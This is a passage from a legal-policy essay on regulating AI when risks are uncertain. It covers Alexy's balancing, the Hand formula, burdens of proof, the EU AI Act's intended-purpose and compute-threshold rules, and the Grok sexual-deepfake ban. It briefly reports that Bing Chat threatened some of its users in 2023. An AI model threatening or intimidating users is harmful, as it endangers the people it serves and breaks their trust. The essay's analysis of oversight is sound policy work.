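Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, proposed a principle that helps to explain both decisions. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more heavily a measure interferes with someone's rights, the more certain its factual premises must be. One can set out the argument for it as follows:

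1. A government that restricts someone's freedom owes that person a reason, and a heavier restriction needs a weightier reason.
2. The reason depends on factual claims, such as that a product is dangerous and that the restriction would reduce the danger.
3. The more likely those claims are to be false, the less weight the reason has.
4. A heavier restriction therefore needs more certain claims, if everything else is equal.

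Suppose a regulator wants to keep a model off the market for a year because it might help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator has to claim that the model can give such help, that people who want a weapon would use it, that they could not get the same help elsewhere, and that a year's delay would prevent attacks instead of just postponing them. If each claim is 70 percent likely to be true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, which is weak support for a year's ban. If the regulator only wants the developer to keep records of its safety tests, the first claim is enough, and it only has to be plausible.

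Alexy also suggested numbers for the comparison. In a simple version, a restriction or a harm counts as 1 if it is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. That number is then multiplied by 1 if the evidence for the restriction or harm is reliable, by ½ if it is plausible and by ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. A ban is a serious restriction that certainly burdens the developer, so it scores 4. A serious harm with the weakest evidence scores 1, which is too low to justify the ban but ties with a light duty. Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. If the evidence improves to plausible, the harm scores 2, which clearly justifies a light duty and ties with a moderate one.

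The scale is crude because one person's serious injury and a million deaths could both score 4. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as implying a balancing method that puts severity first, which would at least separate those two cases.

Alexy's second law, as he states it, protects only the people whom the government restricts. People whom a weapon might kill also have rights, and German constitutional law recognises that a state can violate people's rights by protecting them too little. Those at risk could apply the principle in reverse and argue that the graver the danger a government leaves people in, the more certain it should be that the danger is not real.

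If both versions applied at full strength, a government facing a grave but uncertain danger could neither act nor refrain from acting. There is also a good argument for favouring the developer. A restriction causes it a definite loss, whereas people can imagine a disaster involving almost any product. A government that had to disprove each one before allowing a product would restrict nearly everything.

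But that is an argument against conjecture, which the *Pfizer* test already excludes. Once there is some real evidence of grave danger, it is hard to see why the remaining doubt should count only against the people in danger. It makes more sense to compare the two possible mistakes. A needless three-month delay would cost the developer three months of sales, but nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights if that proves to be the mistake.

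### The Hand formula with an unknown probability

American negligence law has a well-known formula for deciding how much care somebody owes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the accident *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

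B < P × L

Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and would prevent an accident causing $10 billion in losses. Nobody knows the probability of the accident, but experts think it is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

| Probability of the accident | P × L | Does the developer owe the $1 million test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Break-even |
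| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Yes |

The formula can't be applied until somebody chooses a probability, and reasonable ways of choosing one can lead to different results. If the regulator treats the four probabilities in the table as equally likely, their average is about 1 in 3,600 and the expected loss is about $2.8 million, so the developer must run the test. If the regulator instead uses the midpoint of the range in orders of magnitude, about 1 in 32,000, the expected loss is about $316,000 and the developer does not have to run it.

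Averaging is the better method for someone who cares about expected losses, because it gives the unlikely but very costly case its due weight. However, the equal weights are made up. An expert who gave the highest figure a 5 percent chance of being right and split the remaining 95 percent equally among the other three would expect a loss of about $850,000 and would not require the test. A real test would prevent only some accidents, so the probability would have to be higher to justify it.

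### Who has to prove what

A judge can avoid choosing a probability by asking who has the burden of proof. The test is worth its $1 million cost only if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. When a model is new and little is known about it, the regulator cannot show that the probability is above that threshold, and the developer cannot show that it is below. Whichever side has the burden therefore loses on the same evidence, so a procedural rule can decide the whole dispute.

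In *Pfizer*, the company argued that the authorities should have to show that the risk was probable, and that no company could ever prove that its product carried no risk. The Council's side replied that scientific knowledge changes, so a producer must remain able to show that its product meets the conditions for approval. The court put the burden on the authorities but made it fairly light. In the United States, OSHA tried to make industry prove that there was a safe level of benzene, but the Supreme Court did not allow it.

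There are good reasons to put much of the burden on AI developers. They have the model, the computers to test it and the staff who know how it works, and they profit from its release. A regulator would have to get most of its evidence from them anyway.

A developer that has to prove its model safe may also get to choose how to measure safety. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that quantify their own risks produce figures that put their systems in a lower risk category. Proving safety would also burden a small company more than a large one, and no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. A fairer duty would require the developer to carry out specified tests competently and explain the results.

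What has to be proved also matters. For example, a statute might let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

This standard would be much higher than the one in either *Pfizer* or the Benzene case. In the example of the $1 million test, the highest probability was one in a thousand. Few judges would call a risk that small imminent, even though the expected loss is ten times the cost of the test.

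The standard can be defended because blocking a model is about the heaviest burden a government can place on a developer, and Alexy's second law requires strong evidence for a burden that heavy. Requiring an imminent risk is harder to defend when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the government might have to wait until the danger was close, and by then anyone could have a copy.

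### Should evidence come first?

Some researchers think people who propose strict AI laws should have to produce strong evidence. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policy only when the risks meet a high evidentiary standard. An enlarged group published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in 2025. Mougan and colleagues say such work stresses the need to produce evidence faster but leaves open how much testing the law can justify.

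This position has considerable merit. A strict law based on a wrong guess costs money, may protect nobody and can be hard to repeal. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor add that there are no past data for checking estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced models.

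In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that requiring too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Researchers also know less about harms that are hard to measure, and they have no data on a disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

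Casper and colleagues also compare current calls for evidence with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This is the weaker part of their argument, because they chose cases in which the warnings proved right. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and then saw little misuse, so asking for more evidence was reasonable in that case. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. This is a reason to read the article critically, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

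Their point about missing evidence is much stronger, because it holds whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. If the developer alone can see how often its model fails, a government that waits for proof before it requires any disclosure may wait a very long time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, but a duty to report serious incidents hardly qualifies as highly committal. Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They complain that the 2024 article supported incident reporting and monitoring without giving regulators a definite role in either. So the main disagreement is about whether the law should compel companies to produce evidence. Alexy's second law favours compulsion if the duty is light, because lighter duties require less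 proof.

Even the Benzene case offers some support for this. The three justices who said OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not also said it could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the permitted limit. The results would show whether the limit was right and could justify a lower one. A few years later, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to workers in cottonseed mills to justify lowering their exposure to dust. According to the US Department of Justice, medical experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance of those workers, both to protect the most susceptible and to find out how large the risk was.

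In both industries, somebody already knew which substance to measure and which workers to examine. For a general-purpose model, a duty to gather evidence must also specify what the developer should look for and how thoroughly.

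## Can duties wait until the use is known?

One approach is to wait until somebody has chosen a use before deciding what a developer should look for. A company that sells AI for screening job applicants can check whether the AI rejects some groups unfairly, and a company that sells AI for running a water supply can check what happens when the AI fails. Neither has to investigate everything else the underlying model could do. The AI Act started from this approach, and its main duties for hiring, lending and similar uses still follow it.

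### From intended purpose to duty

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A system's category depended mainly on its purpose, which is largely decided by the provider, the company that offers the system under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

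A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider can remove its own system from the high-risk level by declaring that the system poses no significant risk. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format might qualify, because that is a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles the applicants never does. The provider has to record its reasons and register the system.

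The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and foreseeable risks of using it as intended, allow for foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Before sale, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. The provider also needs representative data, technical documentation and a way to monitor the system after sale. The provider of the bank's credit-scoring tool must therefore test it on people like the bank's applicants, but does not have to assess whether it could help a terrorist.

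Foreseeable misuse affects what the provider of a high-risk system must do, but it does not make a system high-risk. The provider of a general writing assistant may know that some customers will use it to rank job applicants, but under the text of the Act, that knowledge alone does not subject the provider to the high-risk duties.

Article 25 deals with customers who change a system's purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency offers the writing assistant to employers as a tool for ranking applicants. The agency was a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original company must supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

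This division of responsibility is sensible because the agency chose the use and knows the most about it. Wang and colleagues see no problem with having many companies in the chain as long as somebody is ultimately responsible. But they warn that repeated changes to a general-purpose model blur the line between one company's work and the next's, which makes oversight more expensive.

### Why legislators added a chapter on models

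The recruitment agency must now describe the data and weaknesses of its system, which is hard because the most important part, the model, came from another company. The model's developer would have had no duties under a law based only on intended purposes, since its model had no particular purpose.

The Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Act during the negotiations. The Act's preamble explains that companies building on a model need to understand it to use it in their products and meet their legal duties. Most developers of such models must therefore document them and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, regardless of the model's planned uses. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to this group.

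### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues doubt that rules for models can accomplish much. AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people. They raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so a legislature can write one set of rules for them. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such concern in common. A rule that covers them all has to omit whatever makes each one risky, which leaves little except technical facts such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

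For example, a law might require a risk report for every model above a certain size. But it would not require the developer to check whether the model invents court cases when it writes legal briefs, which a lawyer's client would care about.

Technical facts are also poor substitutes for risk. A threshold on training computation can miss a misinformation bot that takes little computation to train, yet cover a harmless climate model. It can also go out of date when developers achieve the same ability with less computation. Companies may also redesign products to avoid the rule, as seed producers did when they turned to radiation and chemicals to stay outside Europe's rules on genetic modification.

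The climate model is the weakest of these examples, because a legislature can exclude it by applying the threshold only to general-purpose models, as the AI Act does. The cheap misinformation bot is harder to address, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch thousands of harmless models.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a similar argument with cars. A large pickup truck driven carefully through town at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven by an inexperienced teenager at 90. That is a good argument for speed limits, but governments also set brake standards that manufacturers must meet before anyone knows who will drive the car or where. Even Frazier and Reddie would let high training computation trigger a closer look at a model's data and intended uses.

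Wang and colleagues also leave room for rules that depend on a technical property, as a last resort. They would allow one only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is set up.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

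They give nuclear power as an example of the first condition. Contamination is so severe and lasting that governments control nuclear materials and facilities directly instead of waiting to punish whoever causes an accident.

### A use nobody listed

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. A new use must be at least as risky as those on the list, and the Commission has to consider whether that use has already caused harm. A chatbot that a company sells as a companion for lonely adults falls outside all eight areas. The Act has rules on telling people that they are talking to a machine and on harmful manipulation, but the Council and Parliament would have to amend it to apply the high-risk duties to such a chatbot.

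The three conditions do not help with a use that nobody has thought of, because a regulator must identify a risk before showing that it is plausible or that the technology is responsible for it. For such uses, Wang and colleagues would rely on laws about conduct and its consequences, whatever the technology. These laws have an advantage over a list such as Annex III, because a law against fraud covers a new method of fraud as soon as somebody invents it. But the law is usually applied only after a fraudster has tried the method on someone.

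Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, are an example of a harmful use missing from the list. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was one of the victims, according to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026).

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded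 X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented.

The AI Act originally banned certain practices, such as social scoring, but did not specifically ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban both.

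The bans cover systems whose intended purpose is to make such material. That alone would have caught dedicated "nudify" apps but probably not a general chatbot such as Grok. The amendment therefore also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The provider must also respond when people find ways around these safeguards.

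Wang and colleagues had suggested a similar requirement, that image generators have filters against such pictures. The case fits their conditions well. Anyone can make the images quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, so punishing individual users or ordering websites to remove the pictures does not prevent much of the harm. The harm is severe and well documented, and honest users lose very little from the filters. Wang and colleagues admit that the filters available so far have not been totally successful, but the amendment accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse.

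The bans are also fairly narrow. They do not cover cartoons, consensual images or medical uses, and a user breaks them only by trying to make the forbidden material. Someone who uses a badly protected image generator to draw a landscape does not break them, although the generator's provider may.

### Eleven months from harm to ban

The Grok case gives a rough measure of how long people can wait for protection against a use that the law did not list.

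| Event | Date | Days since the count of Grok images began |
|---|---|---|
| The period covered by the nonprofit's count begins | 29 December 2025 | 0 |
| X restricts the feature | 14 January 2026 | 16 |
| The Commission opens an investigation of X | 26 January 2026 | 28 |
| The European Parliament adopts its amendments | 26 March 2026 | 87 |
| Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement | 7 May 2026 | 129 |
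| The EU publishes the amendment | 24 July 2026 | 207 |
| The bans apply | 2 December 2026 | 338 |

The whole process took 338 days, or about eleven months, and 131 of those days came after the EU had published the final text. In the counted period, Grok had made millions of images in less than two weeks.

Eleven months was quick, partly because a suitable bill to amend the Act happened to be under discussion already. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 for other reasons. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this proposal contained no such ban, and that the Council and Parliament each added one in March. Without that bill, the legislators would have had to start from the beginning, and the AI Act itself took about three years from proposal to publication.

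This count of the delay also starts late, because an app called DeepNude was already generating fake nude images from photographs of women in 2019. Counted from then, the delay was more than seven years, though far fewer people had such tools at the time.

Even now, the bans may be hard to enforce in some countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that national authorities are the main enforcers and that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual turnover. But The Brussels Times (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

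Regulating uses does not deserve all the blame for the delay. The investigation announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) opened after 28 days and relied on a law about online platforms. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, so the Commission did not have to wait for anyone to add deepfakes to a list. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models had also applied since August 2025 and did not prevent the flood of images, although the Commission could not yet fine developers under it. The delay is therefore better evidence against closed lists of uses than in favour of rules for models.

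### Listed uses have to wait too

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The European Union blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of them. Without a standard, a small company might pay a consultant a lot to learn, for example, what the Act means when it requires "sufficiently representative" data.

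The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the postponement leaves people without important safeguards for longer. Some people will wait even longer, because a provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

As a result, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply 28 months before the rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring, which were in the original plan. Unknown uses cannot explain this order, because the risks of credit scoring were among the best understood. A legislature that knows the use can tell who should owe a duty, but somebody still has to work out what the duty requires in practice, and that has taken years.

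### A user who declares no purpose

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant pastes 20 job applications into a general chatbot and asks whom to interview. The chatbot's provider never offered it for hiring, and its terms may forbid that use. The owner has not announced a new purpose and has probably never heard of Annex III. But read literally, Article 25 makes the owner the chatbot's provider, with duties designed for a software company, because the owner has given it a high-risk purpose.

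That would be far too heavy for one afternoon's hiring, and a regulator would be unlikely to find out. Use-based duties work much better when a company advertises a product, because the regulator can see from the advertisement where to look. If the owner were only asking the chatbot for help choosing a babysitter, the Act would impose no duties on the owner, since it exempts private use.

Under the conditions set by Wang and colleagues, a special technical rule seems unwarranted here. Discrimination law already applies to the restaurant, whether the owner screens applicants with a chatbot or on paper. The law works imperfectly because applicants seldom know why they were rejected, but one restaurant can do only limited harm.

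The answer is less clear if 100,000 employers use the same chatbot to screen applicants and it rejects the same people everywhere. The harm then comes largely from the technology, and no single employer can see it. The chatbot's provider might, so it would be reasonable to make the provider check how its model ranks applicants, even though it never sold the model for hiring. The ban on sexual deepfakes similarly applies to a provider because an outcome is foreseeable, even if nobody has declared a purpose.

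### A harm too severe to wait for

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon will not declare that purpose, and people might be dead by the time a regulator learns of it. Wang and colleagues accept that waiting is the wrong approach for catastrophes. A rule about uses is impractical here, and the harm is severe. It is also plausible, because developers' own tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

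It is harder to say how much of the risk comes from the model, because an attacker also needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the "risk chain" from intention to design, living organism and release, and asking which obstacles AI removes at each stage. If AI mainly supplies knowledge, rules that keep dangerous methods out of scientific journals will become much less effective, but controls on materials may still work.

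Controls on materials are especially useful when a model's abilities are unknown, because nobody has to test the model first. A supplier that checks its customers and their orders makes an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. The protection is incomplete, because AI might find a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls.

Restricting a model can also hinder useful research. Wang and colleagues distinguish helping novices make biological weapons from discovering new and deadlier pathogens. Preventing a model from guiding novices through making a known pathogen would probably hinder few scientists. Blocking the abilities that could produce a new pathogen might also block vaccine research. The same rule could therefore meet the cost-benefit condition for the first danger but not for the second.

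So even a strong defence of regulating uses allows governments to regulate some models before anyone has misused them. The conditions help governments decide when to do so, but not which property of a model should trigger the duty. Frazier and Reddie observe that influential laws and proposals in New York, California and the EU all use training computation as the trigger.

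## Can training compute stand in for an unknown risk?

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Legislators have therefore tied duties to the amount of computation. Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The connection is loose, though, and people can make a finished model much better without adding enough computation to cross any legal threshold.

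### Estimating the computation

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with *P* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, the total *C* is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. Using all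 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and place the model far above the threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that can do 300 trillion operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, the total was about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

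### Why regulators like it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several advantages of using training compute as a measure. It is easy to calculate and can be known before release. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. A compute limit is also hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute to stay under it will usually get a worse model.

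Computation also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. The table gives rough costs. It assumes that Nvidia H100 chips run at half their top speed, as in another of the Commission's examples, and rent for $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of its own training.

| Training computation | Legal significance | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
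| 10²³ FLOP | In the EU, a sign that a model is general-purpose | 56,000 | $110,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | In the EU, a presumption of systemic risk | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | In California and New York, a "frontier" model | 56 million | $110 million |

These costs cover only the computation that counts towards the threshold. They leave out salaries and failed experiments, so a company that crosses the EU's higher threshold has probably spent well over $11 million.

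Training computation is a much firmer guide to how well a model predicts text than to whether it has dangerous abilities. Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws", under which a model makes fewer errors in predicting text as its training computation grows. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because the tests count nearly right answers as wrong. That may well be true, but the jump still matters if an ability is harmful only when the model gets the answer exactly right.

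Another reason to watch the largest models for unknown risks is that their abilities are more likely to come as a surprise. When a model is trained with more computation than any before it, nobody has experience with a similar one, whereas a model of ordinary size resembles dozens that people have used for years.

### The EU's two lines

The Commission uses the lower compute threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It thought it impossible to list the abilities that make a model general, so it chose an indicative test of whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it because the models between the two figures were mostly research projects at universities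 and nonprofits.

A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the compute threshold. An unusually versatile model below the threshold may still be general-purpose. Parameter count alone does not determine whether a model crosses the threshold. One model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and is above it because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, while another has 3.8 billion parameters and is below it.

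A provider over the lower line must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, in addition to the documentation already described. The duties on large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic, start at the higher line. Legally, these duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, crossing the higher line only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

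The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because providers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before anyone can test it, which would be impossible if notification depended on the model's tested abilities.

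Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception. The provider has the burden of proof and can use actual or forecast test results as evidence. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider must still return to the Commission if the facts change substantially.

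### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act.

The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begin with the number of parameters, the data and the computation, and also include the model's test results and reach. The law presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is sensible because tools and scaffolding have greatly improved models after training.

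Designation works well for a clearly important model, such as a cheaply trained one that millions of people adopt, but much less well for an unknown ability, because somebody has to find the ability first. The provider of a designated model owes the extra duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model had been on the market for a year by then, the provider would have had no duty to look for systemic risks during that year.

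Until the Commission adopts further tests, the duty to notify depends only on computation, whether used in the original training or in a modification. A provider whose model is below the compute threshold may therefore not have to tell the Commission anything, even though the rules in principle cover a model with high-impact capabilities however little computation it used. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

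### Five times better for 1 percent more

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are roughly the dimensions of a model that Meta released in 2024 as part of its Llama 3 series. The training computation is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 63 percent of the EU's higher threshold. Even if the true figure were 30 percent greater, the model would still be below it.

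Suppose someone fine-tunes the model, using 1 percent as much computation as the original training, and the result performs as well as a model trained with five times the original computation. The compute-equivalent gain is 5.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.063 × 10²⁴ |
| Total that counts towards the threshold | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10 × 10²⁴ |
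| Training that would give the same performance without the enhancement | 32 × 10²⁴ |

The model now performs like one trained with three times the threshold amount of compute, but its official compute total has hardly changed. A 1.6-fold gain would have been enough to match a model at the threshold.

If the original developer does the fine-tuning, it adds the 1 percent to its total and remains well below 10²⁵ FLOP. If another company does it, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning changes the model significantly. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 33 times what the fine-tuning used, so the second company does not become a provider.

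The example uses a gain of 5, which is at the low end of the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler cite but, like the estimates described earlier, may hold only for particular tasks. It also assumes that the developer had not used the technique before release. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so the enhanced model would not be among the most advanced today. The example shows a gap in how the law counts compute, but it does not show that this model is dangerous.

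The example understates the threshold's limits, because fine-tuning uses at least some training computation. A better prompt, a web browser or a program that organises the model's work uses none, so no threshold on training computation can capture these changes.

### The one-third rule

The Commission made the rule relative because training on the same amount of new data takes ten times as much computation if the model has ten times as many parameters. Under a fixed limit, a company adapting a large model would become a provider after training on much less data than a company adapting a small one.

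The one-third threshold gives an odd result for the largest models. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another company could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below the threshold, even though that is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a fixed threshold instead, so fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. A legislature could apply whichever of the two limits is lower.

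Neither kind of limit would affect the 1 percent fine-tuning. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule forward-looking. It justifies the threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to ask of the provider of an open-weight model, which thousands of strangers may be modifying, but it at least makes someone responsible.

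The rule also exempts many harmless companies. A firm that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its washing machines has no useful information about systemic risk, and a lower limit would cover many firms like it. Modifications that use little compute are usually trivial but can be important, so the amount of compute is a poor way to tell which are which.

### Which way should the threshold move?

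The Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep them up to date. So far it has not changed the higher one, which is still 10²⁵ in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

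The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, from about the same time, reports that Epoch counted at least 201 models above the lower threshold and another 126 that might be above it. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so these counts depend on outsiders' estimates. Both counts are now well over a year old.

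In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. A moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training compute so far would bring in only about 14 to 16 new models a year, they estimated.

Whether the threshold is too low depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If this continued, a threshold that covered only the largest models in 2023 would have to rise 64-fold in three years, from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to still cover only the largest.

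Meanwhile, developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability would therefore have to fall in that time from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²³. The two versions of an up-to-date threshold would then differ by a factor of a thousand.

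The Act takes the first view, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind. A relative definition suits a law meant to find surprises, since new abilities will usually appear first in the largest models. It also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable.

Raising the compute threshold over time is harder to defend for a danger already identified. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. The best reply is that society has had time to prepare by then, for example by checking who buys dangerous materials, but this reply holds only if someone has used that time. A regulator could avoid the problem by letting the threshold rise while keeping separate rules for particular dangerous abilities.

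### California and New York

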